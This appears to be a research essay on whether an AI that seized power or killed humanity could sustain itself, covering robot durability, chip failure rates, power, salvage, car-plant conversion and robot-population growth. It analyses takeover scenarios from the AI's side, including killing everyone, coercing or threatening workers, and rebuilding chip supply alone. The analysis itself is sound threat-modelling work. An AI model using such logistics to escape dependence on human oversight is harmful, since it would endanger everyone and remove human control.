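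Lee and Cotra disagree more about robot bodies than about software. Lee points out that robots can dance but struggle to pick something up without crushing it, because they lack the human hand's touch sensors and fine control. Cotra suspects that poor software limits today's robots more than poor hands do, as it did with self-driving cars. If she is right, a better AI could make existing robots far more useful without building anything, whereas if Lee is right, somebody first has to design a better hand and manufacture it in quantity.

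A robot's durability may matter more than its dexterity. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after someone had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. He is more worried about a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. If an AI had ten million robots like this, and another robot needed four hours to replace each motor, repairs would take up less than 5% of the robots' time, counting both the robot under repair and the one fixing it. But the fleet would use 520 million motors a year, which only a large industry could supply. A thousand such robots would use 52,000 a year, which the AI might find in warehouses. Lee similarly says that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could get by with robots that broke every week.

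Lee bases his long forecast partly on having written about Starship, whose small robots deliver lunches along pavements. Six years ago the robots worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but most places still don't have them. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects a mixture of engineering, maintenance and thin profits. This is good evidence of how slowly robots spread when each one has to pay for itself, but weaker evidence about an AI that wanted robots whatever they cost.

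Lee also doubts that AI would know enough to run a chip plant. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this work, since chip plants cannot keep up with demand. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The training helps only if AI has worked in the plants for years before the staff disappear. Otherwise it would have to rely on trial and error, and a single trial in a chip plant can take months.

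### How many people AI needs today

Cotra guesses that the world's AI systems currently depend on tens of millions of people. Nobody has counted them, and she would like someone to map every step of AI production and track how the number shrinks. The number matters for takeover because an AI that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand workers might be able to coerce them or find enough willing ones. She thinks a future AI population could plausibly run on millions of robots and only thousands of people.

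Lee thinks this is far too few, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If robots did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone would still have to be there to do the rest. Other people would have to climb telephone poles or move through crawl spaces to connect cables. Even if machines did 99% of the world's work, the last 1% would occupy about 35 million of today's roughly 3.5 billion workers.

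Lee also expects companies to leave that 1% to people, since a simple robot with a human helper usually costs less than a humanoid robot that can do everything. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary business will produce self-sufficient AI soon. An AI that wanted independence would have its own reason to automate the last 1%, even inefficiently. But while people still controlled the budget, it would have to give them a different reason to spend the money.

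In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says an industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce anything at all, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. She thinks that by the time AI reached supremacy in making and running AI, every army would be fully automated and takeover would be trivial.

To be self-sufficient, the machines need slightly more than adequate production, because they have to replace chips and robots as fast as they fail. Suppose 9% of AI chips failed each year, and the plants, without people, could make only enough new ones to replace 2% of the original stock. The AI population would shrink until it leveled off at about 22% of its original size, where production matches failures. A very inefficient industry could therefore keep some AI running indefinitely, but the population would not grow.

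### Would killing everyone doom the AI?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would probably destroy itself too. Power stations need human operators, and AI chips last only about five to seven years. Replacing them depends on one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few companies at each step and engineers who learn much of their work from one another. Robots with perfect hands would help, but making chips also takes expertise that most people lack.

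The AI could first practise making chips and running its own power grid, but AI Impacts expects people to notice, because this is much easier to detect than whether an AI is lying about its aims. This is less reassuring if Cotra is right that companies will race to automate these industries, because people would then be asking the AI to practise. The AI could also persuade or force people to keep working until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts thinks this would be harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group, since the AI would need the cooperation of workers all over the world.

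The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and therefore wants to survive. Such an AI has a good reason to wait if it is secure, but much less reason if it expects people to shut it down soon. In that case, it might kill everyone even if it would probably not survive alone. For example, it might prefer a 20% chance of surviving alone to a 10% chance of surviving among people.

A commenter objected that the post doesn't cover these problems from the AI's perspective, and so overstates difficulties that an AI could partly avoid in obvious ways, such as by relying on salvage.

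### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

In an online exchange, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines that everyone dies and leaves behind one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip, draws power from a solar panel and controls two robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots repair each other and build more robots from salvaged parts. Byrnes points out that solar panels can work for 30 years, and that students have built fingerless $20,000 robots that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal.

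Byrnes's critic objected that the AI would lose electricity within two weeks, since the grid soon fails without people. When Byrnes explained that the solar panels in his scenario didn't need the grid, the critic conceded that the AI could rebuild supply chains "painfully and slowly". The critic had earlier guessed that AIs that had not already automated the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots.

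In another discussion of the same idea, a sceptic doubted that the robots could multiply, because each generation built from scrap would be less reliable and less precise. Suppose a robot lasts a year and builds a new one every three months, so that it leaves four successors. If each generation lasts 20% less time than the one before, two robots become about 300 by the seventh generation. After that, each robot leaves fewer than one successor and the population shrinks. If every generation lasted as long as the first, the seventh would have almost 33,000 robots. Even if the AI scrapped half the robots it built, the population would then double each generation. The population could therefore grow despite low yield, as long as the robots' quality didn't keep falling.

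An AI would eventually also need new chips. Byrnes argues that chip plants are complicated because companies want to make chips cheaply in bulk, and that an AI could choose simpler and slower methods. Electron-beam lithography draws patterns on a wafer with a beam of electrons instead of printing them with light. It can make finer patterns than ASML's best machines, but it is too slow to be profitable in mass production. Byrnes suggests that an AI could fill square kilometres of warehouses with millions of electron-beam machines, which he thinks are far easier to build than ASML's.

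If one of these took ten days to draw a layer that an optical machine prints in 20 seconds, it would take 43,200 of them to match a single optical machine. An AI with no competitors would not need to match that output. This is a good argument that the AI could do without the most difficult machine in the supply chain. But a chip plant also needs pure silicon, chemicals, and equipment for etching and depositing materials, and building millions of precision machines would itself be mass production.

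The plan also depends on how much computing power each robot needs. Byrnes assumes about one chip for each human-level mind, but acknowledges that some people expect thousands. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had shipped about seven million chips from its two main recent generations outside China by October 2025. These could control about seven million robots at one chip per robot, or about 700 at 10,000 chips per robot.

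### How fast chips fail

Estimates of a chip's lifetime often reflect when owners replace it, not when it stops working. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google's cloud business retired its P100 chips nine years after their launch and Microsoft's retired its V100s after eight, in neither case because the chips had failed. Investors also disagree about chip lifetimes, but their dispute is over how many years a company should spread a chip's cost across in its accounts (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). A chip that no longer earned enough to justify its place in a data centre could still run an AI that had no better hardware.

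The most quoted failure rate is 9% a year. It comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, which suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Faulty chips or their memory caused 220 of these, among 16,384 chips, which works out at about nine a year for every hundred chips. If each of these faults had permanently destroyed a chip, the number left after *t* years would be

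*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 0.91^*t*,

where *N*₀ is the original number. After five years 62% would remain, and after ten years 39%.

But Meta counted interruptions, and many faulty chips work again after a restart. Zeoli prefers figures from Delta, an American research cluster, whose operators replaced six cards. The annual replacement rate was 0.36% for its A100 chips and 0.82% for its newer H100s. Six replacements is a very small sample, and the H100s had been running for only 146 days.

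*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. A job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and faults in the chips or their memory caused just under a third of them. With eight chips in each server, those faults come to about 3.3% of chips a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a much higher figure from an IBM report, which gives hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month.

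| Evidence | Yearly loss if every failure were permanent | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s replaced on Delta | 0.82% | 96% | 92% |
| Chip and memory faults in Meta's newer job | 3.3% | 85% | 71% |
| Chip and memory faults in Llama 3 training | 9% | 62% | 39% |
| Hardware failures at IBM, lower figure | 22% | 30% | 9% |

Only the Delta row counts replacements. The share of other failures that needed a repair varies widely. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of a much smaller cluster in which it resolved 73%.

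Chips may not fail at a steady rate, either. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 19,319 of the older chips in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. About 22% failed, many of them around three and a half years into their lives. Both main types of failure were signs of bad resistors on the circuit boards. An AI that relied on one model of chip could lose a large share of its chips to a shared flaw like this within a year or two. Nvidia first shipped the H100 in late 2022, so nobody yet knows how many will survive ten years.

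The AI would start with a very large stock of chips, however. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million were probably running. It suggests that the total would double or triple in 2026. If 9% of the remaining chips failed each year, 20 million would take almost a century to fall to 2,000, the number Sable starts with in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Ageing would probably shorten that considerably, but an AI that could run on so few chips would probably run short of something else first.

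### Power, cooling and spare parts

The world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is roughly 670 watts per H100 equivalent. A 400-watt solar panel that averages a fifth of its maximum output over day and night supplies 80 watts on average. Byrnes's single panel could therefore run an H100 for only about three hours a day, and running it continuously would take eight or nine panels and some batteries.

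The AI would need about 17,000 solar panels to power 2,000 H100s. Two robots would take years to collect them from rooftops, but the AI could move its chips to an existing solar farm instead. Batteries wear out sooner than panels. After the batteries failed, the AI could still run in daylight, but it would think and work more slowly.

Heat shortens a chip's life. *SSH-Net* (2026), another analysis of the Titan data, finds that chips in the top cage of a cabinet were less likely to survive than those at the bottom. Earlier work on Titan had linked reliability to how well heat escaped. Robots would have to maintain a data centre's fans, pumps and filters to keep it running at full power. Byrnes expects an AI that couldn't replace its chips to keep them free of dust and well below their normal temperature. It could keep them cool by running them at lower power, again giving up speed to make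 them last longer.

Spare parts would be harder to cut back on, because a server can stop when a part much simpler than a chip breaks. In Meta's newer job, drives, cables, switches and other devices all caused interruptions, and one bad part can idle all eight chips in a server. Titan had room for at most 19,200 chips at a time, but more than 30,000 passed through it in seven years, so its operators must have installed over 10,000 replacements.

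Software can already do much of the diagnosis when hardware fails. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of around 2,000 chips that recovered automatically from 98% of hardware failures in July 2025, up from 43% in March. But broken machines still had to wait for outside technicians. An AI on its own would need robots that could open servers and swap parts, and it would have to strip some servers to repair others, as the Taliban could do with their aircraft.

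An AI could choose which servers to strip for parts. In *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that they could rank machines by risk, though they could not predict when a chip would fail. The riskiest 5% of machines later had 64% of the failures. If an AI stripped those machines and the pattern held, the failure rate among the rest would fall from 9% a year to about 3.4%.

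Failures do more harm when many chips work on one task. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training job on 100,000 chips would fail every 18 minutes and take up to ten minutes to recover, leaving 44% of the time for training. Their method raises that share to 80% by letting the unaffected chips keep working. Separate copies of a trained AI largely avoid the problem, since a failure stops only one copy. An AI running on old machines could therefore keep itself running much more easily than it could train a more capable successor.

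### If some people survive

Only some of these disagreements are about production, including Lee's doubts about robot hands and repairs and the question of whether salvaged robots would get worse with each generation. How many chips a robot needs depends on the design of future AI, and better factories would not settle that question. The disagreement over whether rebuilding takes decades or centuries is about speed, which matters much more if somebody can use the time against the AI.

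In Byrnes's salvage story, nobody can interfere with the AI, so it can wait a century for its first chip plant if its machines last that long. If people survived, they could smash solar panels, cut cables and reoccupy data centres, and a few robots collecting scrap could not stop them. They would also know where to look, because five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI.

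The critic thinks the hard part of a takeover is automating enough of the economy to do without people, not killing them. An attack severe enough to end human resistance would also end the trade and transport that the AI's machines depend on. Byrnes answers that an AI could gain control before anything collapsed. He suggests that within days or weeks it could earn or steal a lot of money and break into most of the world's computers, then pay, trick or threaten people into doing what it wanted. He compares the AI to Stalin, who became a dictator without superhuman abilities.

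The critic replies that Stalin was patient and took over a country that already had industry and people to run it. The critic expects a successful AI takeover to look much the same. So the two agree that an AI could rule through people, and disagree mainly about how soon. Cotra also thinks AI could plausibly keep firm control of the world while it still needed people for physical work.

People would go on making chips and repairing power lines for an AI in that position, so it would not have to rely on salvaged machines. But if it still needed tens of millions of workers, they could do it great harm by stopping work together. They could do this until the AI had enough robots to replace them.

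## Converting car factories to build robots

If an AI ruled through people, the pace of robot production would determine how long it needed them. Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The fastest published estimates for making more are based on converting the car industry, which already turns metal, motors, batteries and electronics into about 90 million complicated machines a year.

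### A billion robots a year

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimated in 2025 that converted car plants could build about a billion humanoid robots a year, perhaps in under five years. The calculation goes by weight. A car weighs about 1,500 kilograms and a robot about 80. If the plants turned out half as much weight in robots as they now do in cars, they would make

90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million

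robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. The time limit comes from the Second World War, when car companies switched to planes and tanks in a matter of years. Todd assumes that the robots can truly replace human workers, in which case buyers would want as many as anyone could make. A $10,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour, before maintenance, electricity and computing. Without the car plants, the same growth would take much longer. An industry that started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled its output annually would need 17 years to reach a billion.

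Todd asks readers who know manufacturing to check how feasible the conversion is. Comparing cars and robots by weight probably overstates how many robots the factories could make, because much of a car is large, simple metal parts, while a robot packs dozens of motors and joints into a small body. Denain and Rivière, in a study for Epoch AI, use floor space instead. They estimate that a robot factory could make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, compared with about 0.1 cars for a car factory. At that rate, converting every car plant in the world would yield roughly 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. Even this may be optimistic, because the estimate assumes 60% of the output that the American company Agility is targeting for its robot factory. That factory is supposed to make 10,000 robots a year but now makes at most 500.

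Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, agrees with Todd's five-year estimate for a conversion that people run with wartime urgency. If superintelligent AI directed every stage and governments waived regulations, he guesses that production could reach a billion robots a year within about one year. Growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in that time would take 17 doublings, or one every three weeks.

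Kokotajlo thinks the first robots would be good enough if they could replace factory and construction workers, even if they needed frequent charging, took twice as long as a person on some tasks and wore out within a year. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in September 2025, he said that a rich company with superintelligence would probably buy car factories or form partnerships with their owners. It would make humanoids, self-driving vehicles, mining and construction robots, and machine tools for the next factories. At first it would also rely on human workers coached by AI, as the zones in *AI 2027* do.

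Car plants would be better used to make a variety of machines than only humanoids, because a plant that builds lorries can build self-driving ones with little change. Kokotajlo's one-year figure has weaker support. He took wartime growth and guessed how much superintelligence would speed it up. He also told Rodriguez that producing so many robots would be a bigger bottleneck than teaching an AI to control them.

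### Gears for the joints

Denain and Rivière looked for what would run out first. They found that factory buildings would cause a fairly short delay. An American car plant can refit its assembly lines in six to ten months. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles, though that plant was still going to make vehicles rather than robots. Building a new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries but only six to nine months in China if the budget is unlimited, so Chinese firms would gain little by converting old ones.

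The scarcest robot parts are precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint, while cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful. A small electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer lowers the speed and increases the force so that the motor can lift a heavy limb. Most humanoids need 20 to 40 reducers, of three main types.

| Type of reducer | World output a year | Needed per robot | Robots a year |
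|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints that bear weight | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, often for elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The world's output of planetary reducers would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought every one. Todd's billion robots would need six billion reducers, 2,000 times current annual output.

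The maximum number of robots depends on how capable each one has to be. The figures in the table are for a fairly cheap model without dexterous hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other manufacturers followed, each robot might need three times as many reducers. An AI that accepted cruder robots with simple grippers could build more of them from the same supply of reducers. It could also mount the arms on wheels, which would save the reducers needed for legs.

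Reducers are also much easier to make than chips, because their tolerances are measured in micrometres and making them requires no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a sudden rise in demand. If demand did rise suddenly, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become far more useful at the end of 2027 and that demand jumps. Firms spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of full-speed growth. Denain and Rivière consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. In *AI 2027*, special economic zones reach a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, within a year. Denain and Rivière would find that rate ambitious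 after three years.

Their study assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run everything, and it mostly sets aside robots that build other robots. It therefore doesn't refute Kokotajlo's estimate, which depends on both superintelligent management and, later, robot labour, but it does show what the superintelligence would have to overcome. A better manager could order gear-cutting machines on the first day, waste fewer of them and design robots around the shortage, but would still have to wait for somebody to build the machines.

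Slow adoption could add to the delay if ordinary firms were the buyers. Lee predicts in Asterisk that Waymo's self-driving taxis, which already work, will still take years to replace most human drivers.

### What happened at Willow Run

Todd and Kokotajlo both use the conversion of American car companies in the Second World War as their precedent. Its most famous product was the B-24 bomber, which Ford made at Willow Run in Michigan. Ford converted its organisation to make the bomber, including its managers, production methods and suppliers, but it did not convert a car plant. Before the United States entered the war, Time reported that the car industry would make aircraft parts and engines in new factories tooled for the purpose, and would need at least a year and perhaps 18 months to reach quantity production.

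Ford broke ground at Willow Run on 18 April 1941 and completed its first bomber there 17 months later, in September 1942. The plan was for 200 complete aircraft a month, plus 150 kits of parts for other companies to assemble, according to History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*. The monthly figures below are from an earlier version of The Henry Ford's museum history, *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, except the last, which is from the current version.

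| Period | Complete bombers |
|---|---|
| All of 1942 | 56 |
| January 1943 | 37 |
| February 1943 | 70 |
| March 1943 | 96 |
| April 1943 | 146 |
| April 1944 | 453 |

Between January 1943 and April 1944, output grew twelvefold, doubling about every four months. At its peak, the plant finished a bomber every 63 minutes of working time. But the plant took three years from the start of construction to reach that rate, and critics called it "Will it Run" for much of that time.

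Design changes were a major cause of the delay. Ford's methods used expensive tools made for each part, so they depended on a fixed design, but the government kept changing the aircraft as crews learned what they needed in combat. Many of the first bombers were out of date when they left the plant, so the air force used them mainly for training. It partly solved the problem by letting factories keep building a standard model and making many of the changes afterwards at separate centres, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of its official wartime history. These centres employed more than 45,000 people at their peak.

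Labour was the other problem. The Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943) reported that the plant employed 30,000 people in February 1943 and had lost more than 10,000 since the previous summer, half of them to the armed forces. At the time, Ford's president, Edsel Ford, expected 20 bombers a day by the end of the year, but the plant averaged about 17 per working day in April 1944.

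An AI could probably have dealt with some of this. *The Production Record* cites a study that identified the time needed to expand management as one of the main limits on the speed of the American aircraft programme. The five leading airframe makers started with only a few experienced managers and grew from an average of 3,500 employees each in 1938 to over 100,000 in 1943. Copies of an AI could fill management posts immediately and train new riveters individually.

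However, design changes might cause more trouble for a superintelligent AI, because it would presumably keep finding better robot designs, and each one would make some of the factory's tools obsolete. The AI could keep producing an outdated robot while it prepared the next, as the air force did with its standard bombers, or it could stop the line to retool. Intel avoided this problem in its chip plants by changing nothing until yields were high.

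Ford could also get a proven design and help with production from established companies that were already building the B-24. *The Production Record* notes that Ford needed more of this help than it had expected and started production later than most aircraft makers, although by 1944 it had become the leading example of mass production. No company has yet mass-produced a humanoid that can do most factory work, so a car plant converted to robots would have nobody to learn from.

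### How fast robots could multiply

Converted plants could supply only the first few generations of robots. After that, growth would depend on how fast robots and factories could build more robots and factories. Forethought estimates that, with today's machines and plentiful AI to direct them, the number of robots could at first double in about a year. The most recent doubling worldwide took six years.

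Forethought's preferred calculation compares the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories themselves. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. If all that output had been more buildings and machines, manufacturing could have replaced its own stock in about two years. Forethought assumes that better management by AI would cut this time by a factor of two to four, and that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of human labour, which the calculation leaves out. Its estimate is therefore a year or less.

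The other calculation estimates how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But today's price covers only a small share of a factory's cost, because owners spread that cost over many years, and a robot population that doubled every few months would need new factories almost at once. For this reason, Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years. It then halves that estimate because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the price.

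Both methods measure output in dollars, at prices that would change completely if robots became common. The first method's result also depends heavily on its assumption about AI management, without which the doubling time is two years. Forethought gives a longer doubling time for the real world at the end of its appendix, "on the order of a few years".

Binder's online series *The AI Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar result from much more detailed data. It uses US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it owns. If every industry reinvested all its output, one mix of industries would let them all grow at the same steady rate, and no other mix could sustain faster growth. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find that rate. At a growth rate of *g* a year, output doubles in 0.69 ÷ *g* years (0.69 is the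 natural logarithm of 2).

| Assumptions, with factories on wartime hours | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and AI labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Including the cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Also with dearer mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Also with time to build factories | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Also with people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

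These figures allow for machines wearing out and assume no new technology except the AI and robots that replace workers. The hardest assumption to check is that robots can replace workers everywhere, including in mines and on repair crews.

Slow production ramps reduce growth more than the table suggests. In a simplified economy where new equipment takes *τ* years to become useful, the growth rate satisfies *g* = *a* × exp(−*g* × *τ*), where *a* is the rate with no delay. With *a* = 0.79, a delay of six months gives a doubling time of 14 months. A two-year delay, which is quite possible if every new factory has a ramp like Willow Run's, gives 22 months. Doubling *a* would shorten that only to about 15 months, because new equipment would still take two years to become useful.

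An economy would also need years to reach full speed, since today's industries mostly serve consumers. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that energy production would take about four years to double, and that the robot population would pass 20 million around the same time. Dismantling or repurposing existing buildings and machines would save a few months at most, because most of them are used to make things people need, and much of the rest is housing and shops, which are of little use to heavy industry. That estimate is for the whole economy, so converted car plants could still produce the first few million robots sooner.

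### Robots that wear out

Kokotajlo's crude robots might last a year, while Todd assumes three years. This difference can determine whether robots that build one another grow in number or die out, though it matters little if people are building the robots for some limited purpose.

Suppose that each robot, with its share of the factories, helps build *b* new robots a year, that a fraction *Y* of these work, and that the average robot lasts *L* years before it fails at random. The population then grows at the rate

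*g* = *Y* × *b* − 1/*L*.

With *b* = 0.69 and perfect yield, robots that never wore out would double every year, which matches Forethought's estimate. If robots last three years on average, a third of them fail each year, so the growth rate *g* falls to 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.36 and the doubling time rises to about 1.9 years. If they last one year on average, *g* is 0.69 − 1 = −0.31, and the population halves about every 2.2 years.

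| Robot | New working robots per robot a year | Average life | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wears out | 0.69 | No limit | Doubles every year |
| Todd's lifetime | 0.69 | 3 years | Doubles every 1.9 years |
| Todd's lifetime, 50% yield | 0.345 | 3 years | Takes more than 50 years to double |
| Kokotajlo's lifetime | 0.69 | 1 year | Halves every 2.2 years |
| Kokotajlo's lifetime, half the work to build | 1.38 | 1 year | Doubles every 1.8 years |

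For the population to grow, a robot has to produce more than one working successor before it fails. At 0.69 successors a year, producing one takes about 17 months. A low yield is as harmful as slow work. If half the new robots didn't work, or if robots worked at half speed, a population with a three-year lifetime would barely grow. The figures depend somewhat on how robots fail. If every robot lasted exactly three years, the doubling time would be about 1.2 years, because a growing population consists mostly of young robots. Robots that lasted exactly one year would still die out.

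The last row of the table shows the best answer to this objection. A robot that wears out sooner may take less work to build, and if it takes half the work, its population grows slightly faster than that of the three-year robot. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same reasoning to all equipment. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows more than a billionfold in the 30-year life of a durable machine, so nearly all of the machine's work comes after the economy has grown too large for it to matter much. The owner would do better to build something cheaper now and replace it later. Together with better management and more labour-intensive methods, this could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, although the series describes its figures for cheaper equipment as uncertain.

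Building flimsy robots therefore helps only when it saves enough work. A robot with a badly made elbow motor may take nearly as much work to build as a good one and last a third as long. Short-lived robots also use up more of the scarce parts, unless repair crews can salvage those parts. Todd allows a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance, but a critic points out that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and would probably need two new engines and three new transmissions in that time.

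If people are still building the robots, the robot population levels off instead of collapsing. At three million robots a year, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable, the fleet could reach nine million if each robot lasted three years, but only three million if each lasted one. If each robot did the work of four people, the larger fleet would replace 36 million workers and the smaller one 12 million. Cotra guesses that AI systems now depend on tens of millions of people, so the robots' durability could determine whether three million a year was enough to make an AI independent.

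### Two industries in a race

Suppose two rivals start with the same amount of industry, and one doubles it every year while the other doubles it every two years. The only difference might be that the slower rival's robots last three years and the faster rival's robots last for decades.

| Time since the start | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years | Faster rival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
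| 6 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 19% |
| 2 years | 4 times | 2 times | Twofold |
| 6 years | 64 times | 8 times | Eightfold |

Growing output eightfold in six years would be astonishing by ordinary standards, but the slower rival would still produce only an eighth as much as the faster one. This is the strongest case for the mass-production view, since a fairly modest difference in quality leads to an eightfold difference in quantity.

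The race depends on reinvestment as well as production quality. In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two countries have equally good factories, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first has twice the output. An AI with no population to feed could reinvest nearly everything, which might make up for worse robots. Location also matters. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could achieve industrial dominance even if they lose the race to build human-level AI. China can build a factory in about a third of the time Western countries need, and Chinese companies are rapidly expanding production of reducers.

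An AI's industry would eventually overtake a human economy growing at today's pace, even if poor robots slowed the AI's growth. If human industry doubled every 20 years, an AI that started with 1% as much would catch up in about seven years by doubling its industry every year, or in about 15 by doubling it every two years. Poor robots would therefore delay the AI by about eight years, giving people more time to notice the danger and either attack the factories or build their own robots.

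An AI with no rivals could accept the slower rate, as long as its robots replaced themselves before they failed. A head start can also outweigh slow growth for a while. If the slower industry began three years earlier, the faster one would need three years to catch up, and its owner might not survive that long. Similarly, an AI that seized a country with eight times its rival's industry would stay ahead for six years despite growing more slowly.

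The growth rate matters least if the contest ends early. After six months, the faster rival has only 19% more industry, and much of that may still be in unfinished factories. Willow Run was an outstanding success by 1944, but if the war had ended in April 1943, two years after Ford broke ground, the plant would have contributed 405 complete bombers, about 6% of its eventual total.
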